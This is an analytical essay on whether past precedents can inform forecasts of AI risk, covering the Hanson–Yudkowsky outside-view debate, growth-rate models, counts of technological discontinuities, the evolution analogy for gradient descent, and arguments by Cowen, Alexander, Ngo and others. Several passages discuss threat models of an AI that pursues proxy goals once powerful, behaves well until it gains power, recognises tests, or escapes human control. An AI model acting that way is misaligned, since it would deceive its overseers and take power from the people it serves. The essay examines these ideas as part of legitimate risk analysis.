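Robin Hanson proposed this test in October 2005 on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in future technology. He had begun by asking whether its members overestimated technical change because they imagined how an innovation would come about and ignored how long similar ones had taken. Yudkowsky answered that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. He thought that people tended to choose analogies after deciding on the answer, and that nobody could put a date on AI.

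Hanson replied that predictions of events said to be unlike anything else form a reference class of their own. Predictions about AI that call it unprecedented would belong to this class. A researcher could count how many of the predicted events happened and how long they took, then adjust for other features of the predictions. Hanson wrote that this would give a useful estimate even with no other information.

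Yudkowsky thought Hanson already had a good idea of what the data would show when he chose the class. He asked why Hanson hadn't used predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in "n". No list of cases existed, so whoever collected them would have to decide what counted, and would probably remember famous successes or famous flops depending on which they wanted to find. Yudkowsky would reserve the term "outside view" for cases where one can look up what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing".

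Unlike the last letter of a forecaster's name in the joke, a habit of calling things unique might affect accuracy. In his next message, Hanson quoted Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo, who wrote that people are strongly biased towards treating important decisions as unique, even when they have information about similar ones. If they are right, the mistakes in Hanson's class have a common cause, whether the predictions are about aeroplanes or the end of the world.

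The lack of a list is harder to overcome. A researcher could set the sorting rules before looking at any cases and have people who didn't know the study's purpose apply them. But striking predictions are more likely than dull ones to survive in old books and newspapers, and many predictions have no deadline, so nobody can say they have failed. Hanson replied that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, and pointed out that simple statistical models often beat expert intuition. Those models rely on recorded outcomes, though, and apparently nobody has collected the outcomes he had in mind.

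His count would also measure whether the predicted event happened, which is slightly different from whether past cases were a poor guide to it. Someone who said in 1990 that the internet would reach most homes and be like nothing before it would be counted as right, even though Narayanan and Kapoor think it spread much as electricity did.

### Hanson's history of growth

Hanson did have numbers for another reference class, the times when growth sped up. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. The older figures are really population estimates, since most people lived close to subsistence. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier stage, though he acknowledged that brain size is not economic output.

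He tried two models. The first simply adds several exponential curves, each with its own doubling time, so that the fastest eventually dominates. It needs four curves to fit human history, and it produced the doubling times that Yudkowsky later quoted. The second combines an old economy *x* and a new one *y* as

(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*),

where a larger *a* makes the switch from one to the other more sudden, and *a* = 1 gives the ordinary sum. The best fit was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry, which was much more gradual. With this freedom three curves are enough.

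Hanson predicted the size of the next speed-up by assuming it would multiply the growth rate by about as much as an earlier one had. He predicted its timing by assuming that the industrial economy would double about as many times as an earlier human economy did before a faster one replaced it.

| | Sum of four curves | Hanson's preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Doubling time of the industrial economy | 15 years | 6.3 years |
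| Doubling time after the next speed-up | about 3 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Date of the next speed-up | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |

Hanson called the figures of one to two weeks "remarkably precise", but the precision comes from choosing the second model, which treats the Industrial Revolution as a single jump to growth about 150 times as fast. The first model treats it as two jumps, of about 15-fold and 4-fold, and a repeat of the smaller one would only shorten the doubling time from 15 years to four. The two models fit the data almost equally well, yet the forecast changes from weeks to years depending on the choice of model.

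The preferred model also starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson explained that the economy was still in a long transition to that rate. Three of his five dates had passed before he published them.

Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson gave a simpler version. Farming made the economy grow about 250 times as fast as before and industry about 60 times, so another such change would cut today's doubling time of 15 years to somewhere between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. Starting from the older paper's 6.3 years gives roughly Hanson's range.

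Hanson acknowledged that he had little data. He described the speed-ups before farming as very speculative, and wrote that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue but also foolish to ignore the ones we see. That seems right, and it supports the fairly weak conclusion that nobody should dismiss a third enormous speed-up in growth as absurd, since there have already been at least two.

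He also had reasons for expecting AI to cause it. People can build machines faster than they can raise and educate workers, and the cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown. He thought these facts alone would lead to very rapid growth if machines could do most mental work. Someone convinced by this is no longer relying mainly on the history of farming.

### Excuses and first times

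*"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* quotes Hanson's June 2008 prediction that his projection would meet with "excuses why the next singularity is also an exception", where a singularity is one of his jumps in growth. He reminded readers that people had also said the old rules didn't apply during the dotcom boom. This repeated the 2005 argument, still with no count of how often the exceptions had been real.

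Yudkowsky answered with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. In it, Plato argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must come from death and our souls must survive in Hades. His opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that death and sleep are different things. Plato replies that software managers always claim their project is different too, and that pointing out differences is just a way of avoiding the outside view.

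Phaecrinon then asks how anything can ever happen for the first time. The Wright brothers' plane flew although earlier machines had not. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon calculated what its parts would do, which let them find one of the very few arrangements of metal and fuel, among countless possible ones, that would get there.

Plato, a character Yudkowsky disagrees with, has a surprisingly good answer to this. He says we trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have often been right before. Phaecrinon admits that it is hard to reason about the insides of a new thing whose parts people don't understand well, and a superintelligence would be such a thing. A spacecraft designer and a risk pessimist may both say that their case is new, but the designer belongs to a profession with a long record of predicting how new machines will behave.

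*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two men debated AI at length later in 2008. Hanson looked for someone who had already tried to build tools that rapidly improve themselves, and chose the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to improve his own team's tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing anybody. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

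Engelbart's work is a useful example of how many small improvements a good idea needs before it makes much difference. It isn't an example of a failed prediction of a takeover, however, because, as Hanson acknowledged, Engelbart never suggested there would be one. Yudkowsky asked what distinguished Engelbart from "the two previous occasions" when a takeover had succeeded, by which he didn't mean farming or industry. Yudkowsky credited the success of human brains largely to how quickly their output fed back into further improvement. Each man could again cite a past case, and choosing between the cases required a view about causes.

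### Prophecies of a new world

Taw, a user of the forum LessWrong, used a much simpler reference class, that of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. Taw put the success rate of such beliefs at zero and wrote that people should therefore dismiss the Singularity, by which Yudkowsky means runaway self-improvement by AI.

The success rate of zero depends on how one defines the class. Believers who announced that the world would end on a certain day were all wrong. But farming and industry did create new worlds in the sense that matters to Hanson, and anyone who foresaw an industrial society was right. People rarely call a forecast a prophecy once it has come true, so the class of prophecies tends to leave out the successes. One could just as easily define a class of beliefs that life will go on much as before, and those beliefs have also done badly over the past three centuries.

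Predictions of human extinction will always have a success rate of zero, because nobody would be here to count one that came true. We therefore can't use that record to judge whether the predictions were reckless or reasonable. Predictions of famines, epidemics and wars would be a fairer test, because people survive those and can check the predictions afterward.

Taw's class is still useful against a person who offers only conviction. Many sincere people have felt certain that they lived just before a great transformation, so the feeling is poor evidence of one. The class is less useful against someone who gives a reason that earlier believers didn't have, such as the performance of a particular machine.

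Yudkowsky complained in his 2010 reply that any outcome will match somebody's favourite cases afterwards, whether those are the origin of life, the invention of agriculture or, if nothing much happens, the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. This is a good objection to choosing a reference class after the fact, but the three classes predict different things beforehand, so anyone who states now which one they trust risks being wrong. Choosing beforehand is still difficult because nobody has shown why one class should be more reliable than the others.

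In the comments, Hanson denied that he had tried to end the discussion, since he had written far more about AI than that one projection. He suggested that people compare the track records of the abstractions they use, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky did not object, but thought that if people dropped the labels and listed only the events, they would learn very little about AI from agriculture.

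Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to predict the behavior of aliens. Hanson thought the obvious guide was what had happened when people met in the past. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't instead extrapolate a trend of contact becoming more peaceful as technology advances, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens. The same cases can support opposite forecasts, depending on whether one uses their average or their trend.

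### Counting breaks with the past

The closest thing to Hanson's missing data comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a search for sudden jumps in technology. Researchers collected inventions that might have broken with a trend, looked for historical measurements, and calculated how many years early the progress at each point had come. For example, if something had been improving by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made a century of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years.

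The researchers examined 38 trends, of which 20 contained a jump of at least ten years and 15 contained a jump of at least a hundred. Some trends were so sparse or noisy that a jump meant little, so the researchers also judged by eye which jumps clearly departed from the earlier trend. By this stricter standard, 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained a jump of at least a hundred years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that caused abrupt jumps in technological progress, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and a superconductor. The most dramatic was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

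The researchers treat the 32 percent as a loose upper limit on the rate for technology in general, because they chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate count, in the LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the post assumes, the rate is 8 percent.

The choice of measurement also matters a great deal. Four of the ten events came from three trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Planes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none had the range to cross the ocean without stopping. The first that did was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, so years of gradual improvement appeared in the Atlantic record all at once. Another of the ten, the enormous steamship *Great Eastern*, was about 400 years early if ships were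 expected to grow at a steady exponential rate. Naval ships had been growing along a steeper curve, and by that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early.

Some jumps were also foreseeable. An intercontinental missile has to travel extremely fast to get that far at all. As Grace points out, anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could therefore have predicted a sudden jump in the speed record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic. Past crossing times alone would not have been enough to predict it.

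AI Impacts mostly began with inventions that someone suspected of having broken with the past, so its 32 percent is a rough success rate for such suspicions. But those suspicions were formed in hindsight, when people already knew that the telegraph had worked and many other schemes had not, so people who call something new in advance should be right less often.

Even in hindsight, a technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had caused a jump in progress. The researchers found no jump in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, and they were unsure whether Eli Whitney's cotton gin had caused one. The two AI trends they checked, chess ratings and an image-recognition contest, had no jump of ten or more years' worth of progress. A technology can be new in important ways without causing a jump, so these results count against claims of sudden progress more than claims of novelty.

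Finance has a larger record. *This Time Is Different*, by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, covers eight centuries of financial crises in 66 countries. According to the synopsis at the bookseller Powell's, experts said each time that the old rules of valuation no longer applied and that the situation had little in common with past disasters.

This is good evidence that people often make the claim shortly before events refute it. It does not give the claim's success rate, which would also require counting the times experts said the rules had changed and no crash followed. Financial crises also resemble one another in ways such as heavy borrowing and a sudden loss of confidence, so they come fairly close to meeting Yudkowsky's own condition for trusting the past. The experts were also using novelty to dismiss a warning. Wishful thinking would explain their mistake, but it doesn't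 explain why a risk pessimist would use novelty to dismiss reassurance.

### How much to discount the next claim

If someone built Hanson's dataset and found that 5 percent of novelty claims had been right, a stranger's unsupported claim that AI is different should get a probability of about 5 percent. Evidence that is ten times as likely when such a claim is true as when it is false would raise the odds from 5:95 to 50:95, and the probability to about 34 percent.

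The record would also affect how much weight to give that evidence. If the people who were wrong about the dotcom boom also had detailed and persuasive arguments, then a persuasive argument is not ten times as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one. A good dataset might lower confidence more by reducing that ratio than by supplying the starting figure of 5 percent.

A poor track record for claims of novelty could not show that the next claim is false. If 3 percent of such claims were true, a hundred independent claims would still all fail about one time in twenty. Early in 1945, someone could have cited a thousand years of slow progress in explosives, and no doubt many boastful inventors, against the physicists working on the bomb. But the physicists had a specific reason to expect a break, because a nuclear chain reaction releases far more energy than a chemical one. Experiments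 on fission were much better evidence about that than the reputation of people who announce breakthroughs.

The same applies to a claim that AI is new in a specific respect. If the claim is that AI systems can redesign themselves without human help, researchers can observe how much help the systems still need. The better those observations are, the less it matters how often people who made such claims in the past were right. That record deserves more weight when nobody can observe the difference yet, as with the behaviour of an AI able to take over.

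Someone who gives little weight to the claim that AI is too new for any precedent still has to decide which precedents to use, such as the slow spread of electricity or the rise of human beings over the other apes.

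## Whether the objection discards both sides' precedents

If no past case is evidence about AI, neither side can use precedents. People could not cite the slow spread of electricity or the safety of aviation as reasons for comfort, or the rise of human beings over the other apes, the displacement of other species, the Spanish conquests or evolution as reasons for alarm.

A past case is evidence about disaster if taking it into account changes the probability of disaster. The unrestricted objection implies that no past case does this, whichever side cites it. Someone who thinks the apes raise the probability but electricity doesn't change it must believe that the apes share something relevant with AI that electricity doesn't. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from AI being new.

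People who accept the objection can still use past cases to refute general rules. Whatever AI turns out to be like, human evolution is a counterexample to the rule that selection always produces the kind of mind it selects for, and the electric motor is a counterexample to the rule that powerful inventions always end in disaster. People who accept the objection can also argue on an opponent's terms, as Yudkowsky did when he said which reference class he would pick if he had to, but neither kind of argument provides evidence about AI.

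In practice, hardly anyone gives up every precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares keep evolution, and Narayanan and Kapoor keep the history of technology.

### Evolution as a precedent

Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the safety record of cars and planes, but they rely on an analogy with evolution in a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The forum post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* sums up the analogy by saying that evolution shaped people purely for reproduction, yet people don't mind wearing condoms. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' desires for food and sex because they generally led to more children. Many people satisfied those desires without having children once they had the means to do so.

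Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a network to improve its output. Like natural selection, it favours whatever performs well. An AI trained to be helpful might therefore want something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training, and pursue it once it had more power.

The best defence of keeping evolution as a precedent is that it is the only process that has produced a general intelligence by optimising from the outside. Doomimir, the pessimist in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, gives this as his reason for bringing it up. He admits that gradient descent works differently but doesn't think the differences affect the lessons he draws.

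That needs an argument, because the differences are large. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement. Natural selection can change only genes, and its results have to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent directly adjusts each of a network's billions or trillions of numbers.

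They think this makes AI less likely to be kind. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and because the genome could hold so little, the simplest way to look like a good friend was to be one. Gradient descent can teach a model an enormous number of conversational patterns, so the model can talk like a friend without being one, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

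Barnett and colleagues start from the same difference and reach the opposite conclusion. Natural selection controls what animals want only loosely, because it has to work through the genome, so it isn't surprising that people want things other than children. Gradient descent acts directly on the network that produces the behaviour, which makes it more like learning during a lifetime. Someone raised in a culture where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

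The difference doesn't fully support either conclusion. Finer control should bring an AI's behaviour in training closer to what its developers reward, but several different goals could produce that behaviour, and we can't tell from the size of the genome which of them an AI will have. The child in the lending example also starts with social instincts that evolved through natural selection, and an AI may lack them.

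Some pessimists also use evolution as a precedent for how fast AI could advance. Human abilities grew enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, and Soares expects an AI's abilities to leap forward similarly while its good behaviour fails to keep up. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope attributes the human leap to a cause peculiar to evolution. An animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, but nearly all of that knowledge is lost when it dies. Humans began to pass on their knowledge through culture, so it accumulated far faster than genes could change. Gradient descent keeps what a network has learned from one step to the next, so AI training has no comparable loss to eliminate.

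This disanalogy weakens the inference about speed but not the one about goals, to which Pope has a separate objection. A city dweller who uses condoms grew up in the city and learned what to want there, so she is a new system trained in a new environment, not an old system shaped on the savannah and behaving differently in the city. But her genes did come from the savannah, so the objection depends on whether an AI's training corresponds to her genes or to her upbringing.

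Selective breeding may be a closer precedent, since breeders, like AI developers, choose the traits they want. Paul Christiano thinks that people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, and that a carefully run programme might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of present humans. This precedent is more comforting than natural selection. But breeders have never had to control animals cleverer than themselves, which is the situation the pessimists worry about.

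Evolution would deserve more weight as a precedent if people had also used it to predict other facts about neural networks. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, a forum discussion, lists candidates. One is that people who try to trick a model can usually beat people who try to protect it, which the comparison with evolution suggests because arms races are very common in nature. But researchers had already known for years that neural networks are easy to trick, so this is more an explanation than a prediction.

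The defence therefore supports the modest conclusion that selecting for one thing can produce minds that want others, since evolution did this. But Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and a single case can't support a claim that strong unless people understand the mechanism very well. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that biologists are still guessing at how human values evolved.

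### The history of technology as a precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any past case can supply a probability of extinction from AI, but they rely on history for nearly everything else. They dismiss the Industrial Revolution as a reference class in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, yet in *AI as Normal Technology* they cite its harsh working conditions and inequality as a precedent for the harm AI may do to society.

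Their best defence is that the economy and safety are different questions. The Industrial Revolution can show what happens to workers when machines take over much of their work, but not whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other. On safety, they argue that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard.

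This defence works for the economy, where the question is how quickly firms and institutions change. It works less well for safety, because much of Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument also comes from history. They reject nuclear weapons as a comparison for accidents with civilian AI and call nuclear power the right one. Countries raced to build bombs but not unsafe power stations, since the people living nearby would suffer from an accident, and in many countries a backlash held the industry back.

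Narayanan and Kapoor say nuclear power is the better comparison because the harm falls mainly on the country that takes the risk. Pessimists deny that this would be true of an AI that escaped human control. The nuclear power precedent is relevant to a faulty medical program, but it applies to a superintelligence only if one already assumes that the damage would stay local.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite some history that counts against their position. Safer self-driving car companies have done better. Waymo leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media companies, by contrast, have arguably neglected safety, and regulators have been slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove that a news feed caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

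They are less careful about an AI that behaves well until it has power. Their answer to the paperclip story, that a system must first succeed in smaller jobs, relies on what they call "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". This is a generalisation from past technologies, very few of which could recognise a test and behave differently because of it. They are therefore using precedent to answer a question on which they themselves say it is no guide to the odds. They also have other reasons for confidence, such as the ability to examine a system's inner workings.

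Their critics rely on precedent too. *AI is not normal technology* disputes their essay partly by using the history of chess as a parallel for how well their argument may hold up over time.

### "But AI is Different"

*But AI is Different*, an anonymous essay from May 2026, accuses pessimists of appealing to novelty whenever history is against them. The author gives three examples:

- **Control:** people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so they can control AI. Pessimists reply that slaves had limited power and broadly human goals, whereas a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien.
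- **Optimisation:** humans and chimpanzees don't pursue any single goal relentlessly, so there is little reason to expect AI to. Pessimists reply that a sufficiently intelligent system will find goals to pursue and workarounds nobody can foresee.
- **Self-improvement:** AI progress depends on computing hardware that takes time to build, and no firm has fired its programmers to buy more of it. Pessimists reply that a cleverer system will get around limits that look firm to us.

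The author describes three ways in which pessimists can keep evidence from counting against the premise that AI is different. They can say that they mean a superintelligence, which no sample of past cases includes. They can suppose that the system will be intelligent enough to overcome any obstacle. And because nobody has described the future system in detail, they can suppose that it differs from a past case in whatever way the argument requires. The author thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1 percent or at 50 percent.

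This is a fair criticism of anyone who says that more intelligence would overcome every obstacle, because nobody can check a claim about workarounds that nobody can foresee. But the reply about slaves names two differences, in power and in goals, and historians can investigate whether masters kept control because of them. People can also observe whether AI systems improve themselves. The essay says that current systems don't, although Anthropic's Claude Code was by then writing most of its own code. If AI had contributed nothing to its own development, that would have been some evidence against the pessimists.

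The author also argues that the same premise would support conclusions nobody accepts. The internet and social media were new as well, and people still compare them with the past. This is a good reply to someone who says only that AI is different, since the same could have been said of those technologies, but it is weaker against someone who names a feature of AI that the internet lacked.

The essay quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries to show how badly such reasoning predicts the world. The revolutionaries argued fiercely about whether Russia was unique and whether to put their faith in the working class or the people as a whole. None of them anticipated what Patel now considers far more important to economic development, such as voluntary exchange and knowledge dispersed among many people. Patel suspects that debates about AI may be missing something equally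 important.

The author then gives what the essay calls a stronger argument. Historians have full archives and still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists can't agree on how much the internet added to GDP. If people can't explain events that have already happened, they should do even worse at predicting an unprecedented system by pure reasoning. This doesn't quite follow, because predicting an event can be easier than working out how much each cause contributed to it. Someone in 1995 could have predicted that the internet would spread without knowing how much it would add to GDP.

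A commenter, who claims to be an autonomous AI agent, pointed out that the argument also applies to people who say AI is like something familiar, because putting AI into a reference class is as uncertain as taking it out of one. In the author's own example, if nobody knows for certain why slavery ended, nobody can be very sure what kept it going, or whether the same thing would keep an AI under control. The commenter thinks this uncertainty favours caution, but that conclusion requires a further argument about what to believe once all precedents are discarded.

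Another commenter thinks the usefulness of history depends on the question. The commenter considers it a pretty good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but finds it dubious to infer from electricity, television and phones that AI won't automate all mental work, because AI has a much clearer way of doing so than they had. The commenter sees no good alternative to reasoning about concepts when asking whether people will lose power to AI, but admits that no approach works especially well.

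This is a sensible way to limit the novelty objection, and it resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's own division between the economy and safety. But the commenter gives up on history a little too soon. Freitas-Groff considered precedents on both sides to estimate the share of humanity's present resources that AI might come to control. The starting estimates ranged widely, from 5 to 60 percent, and were generally well above those for extinction.

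### A critic of both sides

*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) applies the same standard to everybody. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, collected ten comparisons that people use to explain the danger of AI, including a superior alien species, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. He thinks such comparisons reveal almost nothing about how real AI systems work, yet leave listeners feeling that they understand those systems.

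Barnett's main example comes from a podcast interview with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk. She compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. Each comparison shows that an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. He suspects that the retriever would have undermined her thesis.

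Barnett applies the same standard to a comparison that makes AI sound safe. Some people think of AI as a tool like Google Maps. Cotra objected that programmers wrote Google Maps line by line, whereas nobody writes an AI's behaviour that way. Barnett agrees with her and asks pessimists to examine their own comparisons as strictly. He accepts analogies as a way to explain an idea, but thinks anyone who uses them as evidence should look for all the relevant cases, including those that count against their conclusion, and see how often each outcome occurred.

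Chris Leong, commenting under the essay, thought the podcast had been fairer than Barnett allowed, because the host had brought up the view of AI as a tool. Leong suggested that writers pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain why theirs is better. David Manheim doubted that Barnett had a better alternative. Barnett expected AI systems to fit into society as helpers and friends, and called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim replied that an extrapolation without an explicit model is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". He has a point, since a trend is also a set of past cases. But Barnett had said plainly that this picture of the future was not an argument.

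Barnett followed his 2024 rule less closely in the essay he wrote with his Mechanize colleagues in 2025. They cite cars, planes, electricity and "countless other technologies" that became safer through trial and error. Under the rule, they should also have looked for technologies where this process worked badly, and social media is an obvious candidate.

They also dismiss a comparison in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people enslaving young dragons, which grow up and together burn their masters. They object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer. But the people in their own example, who become cleverer over many generations of genetic engineering, don't exist either. They could answer that the example only illustrates how intermediate stages give people time to correct mistakes, but then the dragons can illustrate how those stages might fail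 to help.

### Differences that remove one side's precedents

A pessimist can reject cars as a precedent because no car was ever smarter than the people who made it, and still cite the apes, who did meet a smarter species. Apes never designed human beings, trained them to be useful or tested them before release, so an optimist can reject that precedent and still cite cars.

Both differences are real, but each speaker still has to show that the outcome of the discarded case depended on the difference they chose. Neither difference has much to do with AI being unprecedented in general. Someone who says only that AI is too new for history to apply has to give up both the car and the ape precedents. If they give up only one, they are relying on some such difference, and nobody can examine it until they say what it is.

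## What follows if every precedent is set aside: safety, disaster or neither

Someone who sets aside the car, the apes and every other precedent still has to decide what to expect from AI. Some people in roughly this position conclude that humanity should press ahead, and others that we should expect disaster by default. Each conclusion needs a further premise, because neither follows from ignorance alone.

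### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Tyler Cowen's *There is no turning back on AI* (2023) makes a well-known argument for pressing ahead. Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, first posted the essay on his blog that March as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He thinks most living Americans have known only a calm stretch of history, when their country dominated much of the world and technology never changed radically. He argues that AI will end that calm and that nobody can say what comes next. When printing began, nobody really foresaw that it would help bring about the scientific revolution, or that it would one day spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as pretty unlikely.

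He also distrusts long arguments for disaster. He writes that destroying things is easier than creating them, so it is easy to tell a story in which everything blows up and hard to see how the parts of a changed society would fit together. People who imagine the future from scratch therefore become gloomier the longer they talk. This is a good warning about imagination, but the premise also counts against him, because if destruction really is easier than creation, we have a reason to expect more of it.

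Cowen expects to be asked whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. In his view the calm is ending anyway, so people should ask whether they will at least get something in return for the upheaval. He thinks AI could make intelligence much more widely available, help with other threats to humanity and prolong American leadership. He expects that waiting would leave Americans with a "more Chinese" version of the problem, and he sees no chance of an international agreement.

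He also asks what kind of civilisation turns away from more intelligence, and wonders whether one with so little confidence might perish with or without AI. He thinks a long historical perspective makes it obvious that "we should take the plunge".

Cowen argues from precedent that societies do better when they accept changes they can't foresee, citing fire and printing as changes that were worth having. People who think AI is too new for any precedent to apply can't use that evidence, and those who do use it still have to ask whether printing ever threatened to kill everybody, since a society can reasonably risk changes it will survive.

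In *Thinking about Life with AI*, published on Daily Nous, Justin Weinberg points out that calling AI as unpredictable as fire is itself a bold prediction. He looked at *Popular Mechanics*' 1950 forecasts for the year 2000. He thought the magazine did fairly well on technology, such as video calls, but failed to foresee how odd it would seem to leave all the cleaning to "the housewife of 2000". A reader thought this was too generous, because the magazine also expected people to melt their dirty plates down the drain. Either way, uncertainty about the future isn't a reason to stop asking which outcomes are more likely.

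### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what was about to happen, but that would hardly be a reason to stop worrying.

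Alexander couldn't tell what the strongest version of Cowen's argument was, so he tried several. One was that things very rarely kill off humanity, so we should assume that low rate unless we have strong evidence against it. But the rate depends on the reference class. By Alexander's count, humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, but a more intelligent species has wiped out the one it came from about a dozen times. The second count is uncertain, because an ancestral species can also disappear by evolving into its descendants. Someone who has set aside every precedent can't use either figure.

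Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one possibility among many. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or colonise Venus, and if there are a hundred such stories, the one in which they kill everyone has only a 1 percent chance. Alexander replies that anyone could shrink the figure further by making up more stories. Even if each story did have a 1 percent chance, the risk of extinction would depend on how many of them end with everyone dead, so forty such stories would make it 40 percent.

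Alexander's last guess is that Cowen treats an unproven danger as no danger. He compares this to doctors who found no studies of whether the new coronavirus could spread between people and told everyone to relax, even though they also had no evidence that it couldn't.

Cowen expects a great deal of harmful disruption and has funded some work on alignment, so "It will be fine" is an unfair summary of his view. His main conclusion is about what to do, and it depends on his claim that standing still is impossible. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that worried people need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give up freedom because of a risk that is far from certain. That resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view of who carries the burden of proof. But Alexander is right that Cowen also tells readers how worried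 to be. Cowen writes that the risk "simply should not impress you very much", and ignorance about the outcome can't justify that conclusion.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a similar problem. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. This is also counting scenarios, with two on the list instead of a hundred. It would give 50 percent each to the aliens being missionaries, scientists and long dead, which adds up to 150 percent. His estimate of a 33 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction doesn't depend on this rule, because it comes from thinking about AI.

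### Two ways of reporting a belief

Richard Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, gives a more sympathetic account of people who react as Cowen does. The economist Frank Knight distinguished ordinary risk from a deeper uncertainty. According to *Knightian uncertainty*, a Harvard Law School paper, this deeper uncertainty exists when people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes they can imagine. Ngo uses "Knightian" to describe possible gaps in one's picture of the world that one can't account for directly.

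Ngo writes that some people report whatever their picture of the world implies, while others first adjust for what it may be missing. Someone who adjusts might be unable to imagine people and aliens ever cooperating but still put the chance at 10, 20 or 30 percent. Ngo thinks this is reasonable because the hardest part of thinking about the future is often knowing what to ask. Two hundred years ago, a person wondering whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023 couldn't have thought of computer science.

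The two habits cause misunderstandings. When a pessimist puts the chance of extinction at 90 percent, a listener who adjusts takes this as a claim to see the future more clearly than anyone can, and dismisses it without looking at the reasons. Ngo had this trouble in his debate with Yudkowsky. He advises pessimists to say instead that they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. A listener could then discuss the pessimist's reasons while putting the risk at 10 or 50 percent.

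Ngo's account explains why someone might reasonably reject a forecast of 90 percent risk, but it doesn't justify concluding that the risk is negligible. A commenter under Ngo's essay pointed out that doubting your model should lower your estimate of the risk only if whatever you fall back on is reassuring. Most people would fall back on the history of technology, but the novelty objection rules that out.

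Another commenter thought Cowen's disagreement with Yudkowsky was more than a misunderstanding. As this commenter paraphrased him, Cowen believes that our civilisation depends on being optimistic about what it can't foresee and letting people act on their own judgement, and that we should keep doing what worked. Ngo agreed that there were deep philosophical disagreements, but didn't know whether they would matter much once people discussed the details.

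### Disaster as the default

Some pessimists conclude from the same ignorance that disaster is the most likely outcome. They argue that nobody knows what a superintelligence will want, but most of the things it could want would give it a reason to take power from people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) expresses part of this argument as an "Anna Karenina principle" that there is only one way to specify an AI's goals correctly and many ways to get them wrong.

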